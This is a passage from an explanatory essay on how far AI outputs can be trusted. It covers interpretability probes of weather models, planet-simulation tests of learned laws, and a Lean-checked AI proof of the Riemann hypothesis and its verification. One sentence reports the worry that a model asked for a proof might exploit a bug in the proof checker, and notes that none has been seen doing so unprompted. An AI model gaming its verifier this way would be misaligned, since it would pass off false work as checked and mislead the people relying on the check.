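MacMillan and Ouellette found no feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled high-pressure system blocks the usual flow of weather. The best candidate scored 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. As with the chess probes, a failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) cites work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features.

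### The right path and the wrong force

A feature that tracks cyclones doesn't show that a model has learned the laws behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this difference using planets, where everyone knows the law. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

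F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and spacecraft, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing.

The researchers simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for new solar systems. They then gave it 1% of the correct forces on the planets in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. This should have been easy for a model that had been using something like Newton's law, but the transformer's predictions were poor.

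The researchers repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law (one was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, which had learned only from the planets' paths. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, because the force on a heavier planet is greater but the planet is also harder to move. The paths do show distance, though, and three of the five formulas leave it out.

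Many procedures can produce the same correct path, so a score for predicting paths can't distinguish between them. Asking for the force helps because someone who knows only the ellipses can't work it out. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers asked one model to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The model had retained little beyond the information required to predict the next move.

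Pangu's hurricanes suggest that it learned something more general than the planet model did. But Hakim and Masanam tested it only on predicting weather, the task it was trained for, so their results don't show that it could do a new kind of task.

### From weather to politics

A weather model is scored at about a million grid points for each variable every day, although neighboring points mostly share the same weather. An AI forecaster in FutureEval gets about a hundred questions a season. Exchange rates and share prices have daily outcomes, so a system that forecasts them could earn trust much as AIFS did, but most political questions resolve only once. ECMWF can also compare AIFS with a physics-based forecast of the same day's weather. The nearest equivalent in politics is a team of good human forecasters.

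Researchers could still change an AI forecaster's starting information, as in the coalition example, where only the market price changed. They could also check that the forecast for an election on another continent hardly changes. But they would know only whether a forecast should rise or fall, whereas Hakim and Masanam could also check the timing of a weather model's response.

The cyclone test would be much harder to repeat with a language model. Sun and colleagues could find strong cyclones with a pressure threshold, but no simple rule finds every text shaped by the 2008 financial crisis. Economists could instead try the test on a small model trained only on figures such as output, prices and unemployment. They would remove every severe recession from the training data and ask the model to forecast one. If it failed as FourCastNet did, it would forecast a mild slowdown, and economists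 could not have foreseen the error from its good record in normal years. Language models are trained on accounts of crises in many countries, which may help as Pacific storms helped with Atlantic ones, but only if the next crisis works like an earlier one.

The planet experiment matters most to people who, like the campaign manager, want to change the outcome. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when inflation is high. A forecaster could learn to predict high inflation after a rate rise and usually be right, even if the rise itself lowers inflation. But a central bank that used the same pattern to decide whether to raise rates would wrongly conclude that raising them increases inflation.

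## Computer-checked proofs: certain of the answer before anyone has followed it

Mathematicians can now be sure that an argument is right before any of them has followed it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

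The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and there is a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line. The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a simple formula.

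### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel. Suppose a proof has established that n is divisible by 4 and that any number divisible by 4 is even, and it concludes that n is even. The kernel compares the first fact with the condition in the second and accepts the conclusion if they match exactly. This check does not depend on the purpose of the proof or on the steps that come later. Kirchner and colleagues had to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker could judge, but a formal proof already consists of steps small enough for the kernel to check. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

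The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The formal version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would probably be noticed. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. Lean would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by 4 is a sum of two primes, since there are no such numbers.

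Checking a statement can take a lot of reading. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Code can also prove less than readers assume. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

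Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the version in Lean's library, so nobody could have adjusted the definitions to suit the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no hidden assumptions.

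The kernel could have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unprompted. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Together, these checks leave very little doubt that a proof they accept is correct.

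### Shorter is not the same as clearer

Much of the code builds tools rather than making the argument. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. Many of the tools are established mathematics that Lean's library had lacked. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) says that volunteers cut the code by about a fifth within days.

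On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite of the proof, made with Claude, in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. The edition meant for people to read is about four times as long, with about 300,000 lines plus explanatory comments and a guide. The next day, all six kernels that Rubinstein used accepted the compact edition, so the proof was now over 200 times shorter and just as certain.

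Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate assumes that the original would take 250,000 pages written out, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, for which the same method would give about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because the compact code probably fits more mathematics into each line than the original does.

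Progress soon slowed. By 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of definitions and intermediate results that the theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, who once did research on the zeta function, still doesn't find the proof elegant and thinks shortening it will take a bigger idea.

### How much people understand so far

On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. Alpöge had worked on all three with heavy use of AI. The first, about the equations for an ideal fluid, had a proof that people could read. The second, about fluids with friction, had a paper whose strategy was broadly clear, but the paper still needed to be written properly. The third, on the Riemann hypothesis, was the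 least digested.

Even so, its outline is not hard to follow. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The proof first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay within an upper limit throughout some very long ranges of numbers. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push a sum above the limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero can exist. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

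The hard part is proving the limit. For sums over numbers up to x, this takes chains of about √x "theta lifts", each turning one highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a draft from 22 November written with the help of AI models, shows how the hypothesis follows from a limit of this kind. It reduces the limit to thirteen further statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so the gap is only in the explanation.

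Tao's first impression was that the argument uses the full power of modern developments in two large areas of number theory and geometry. So the proof is superhuman in that nobody had managed one in 167 years, but people invented many of its tools. It may turn out to be less alien than its length suggests, just as some of AlphaGo's moves turned out to be less alien than they first seemed. Alpöge can't yet explain it all either, and in a post that Landymore quotes, he admitted that he "can't produce anything readable anyway". Interest in the proof is high, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture on it in Cambridge on 1 December.

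An AI-assisted proof of a hard problem can be readable. The ideal-fluid result at the top of Tao's list shows that a solution of the equations can break down in finite time. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote the proof for human readers, with heavy AI assistance, and it also has a Lean version that a computer can check.

### Does a proof have to be readable?

Mathematicians argued about this long before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring countries must have different colors. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could go through by hand, and a computer took more than a thousand hours to check them.

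The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can check it themselves. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs are clear, but later ones are too long for anyone to follow, and the Martians eventually accept a theorem because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was much the same. The four-color theorem might well be true, but mathematicians would know it partly from empirical evidence, as physicists know their results.

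De Toffoli and Duede make a related objection to the new proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A traditional proof lets readers see for themselves that a theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs need to be intelligible so that mathematicians can share and build on the ideas.

The comparison with Simon fits a forecaster known only by its track record better than it fits Lean. The Martians had only Simon's past successes to go on. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the whole Riemann proof through a checker, so they don't have to trust Claude. They still have to trust software, but they can write a new checker if they distrust the existing ones.

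A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Whether people need to understand a proof depends on what they want it for. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, in theory all that matters is that a proof exists. Langley was writing about software, where people mostly want to know that a program works. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis would be enough to establish those. But someone who wants to use the proof's method on another problem has to understand how it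 works.

Publishing a readable version alongside the code again raises the problem of faithfulness, since the readable version may not match the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's earlier result on fluids doesn't correspond to the written proof. In that case, the Lean proof verifies the theorem but not the explanation that people read.

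### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests of AI have no proof-checking kernel, so graders compare a model's answers with solutions that people worked out. Schwarz says in The Transcript Desk that experts who try to write such tests for the leading AI companies are finding they are no longer smarter than the models.

An answer key becomes less useful as the system being tested approaches the skill of the people who wrote the key. Suppose the key to a physics test has three mistakes in 50 questions and the model makes one, on a different question. They disagree on four questions, and the key is wrong on three of them. The model appears to score 92% when it should have 98%. A kernel doesn't have this weakness, because it applies fixed rules to each step and doesn't need an answer key.

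Physicists can settle a disagreement over a calculation by going through both versions until they find the mistake. When two AI forecasters disagreed about the Nigerian strike, reviewers could compare the evidence each had used, but they had no step-by-step calculation to check between the evidence and either number.

### Which parts of a forecast can be checked

No program can certify a forecaster's probability, because there are no agreed axioms from which it follows. The outcome doesn't settle whether the probability was reasonable either. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Those forecasters may have given 2026 a reasonable chance even if their best guess was 2035, so the date alone can't show whether their forecast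 was as foolish as it now looks.

However, much of the work behind a forecast can be checked. Schwarz estimated in The Transcript Desk that more than 80% of that work is research and reasoning about verifiable things in the present. When FutureSearch built its first forecaster in 2023, bad forecasts came mainly from wrong facts about the present, which any expert could spot by reading the output. The company created a separate research test, Deep Research Bench, because a system that failed at research could not forecast well.

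The 7% forecast for halving the rate of colds by 2040 divides up like this.

| Part of the forecast | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|
| More than 200 viruses cause colds, and there is no vaccine | Look at the cited sources |
| The project's timetable leaves little time before 2040 | Read the timetable and count the years |
| New vaccines usually take a long time to reach the public | Count past cases, after choosing which ones are comparable |
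| The United States doesn't routinely count colds | Look at what its health agencies publish |
| Four independent hurdles with even odds leave about 6% | Multiply |
| Each hurdle really has about even odds, and they are independent | No direct check |

Software could do most of the first five checks, including confirming that each of the 212 sources supports the claim attached to it. People would still have to check that the question means what they intended, as they do with a formal theorem. The human superforecaster's answer depended on this kind of ambiguity in the question's meaning.

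The last row has a large effect on the answer. If the chance of clearing each hurdle is 40% instead of 50%, the total falls from about 6% to under 3%. If it is 60%, the total rises to 13%. Two readers could therefore agree on every fact and still reach totals that differ by a factor of five. If projects that clear one hurdle are more likely to clear the others, perhaps because they are rich, the total is higher still.

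Schwarz's 80% is a rough estimate, and it measures work, not accuracy. In Ye and colleagues' training experiment, better research accounted for only a small part of the gain in accuracy. The boundary between what readers can and can't check is also blurred. With the Brazilian recycling bill, anyone could look up the date of the climate summit, but there may have been no source that settled how badly the government wanted the bill, even though that was also a fact about the present. Schwarz says that basic research is becoming cheap and widely available. If so, the remaining differences between good forecasters will increasingly come from the parts that readers can't check.
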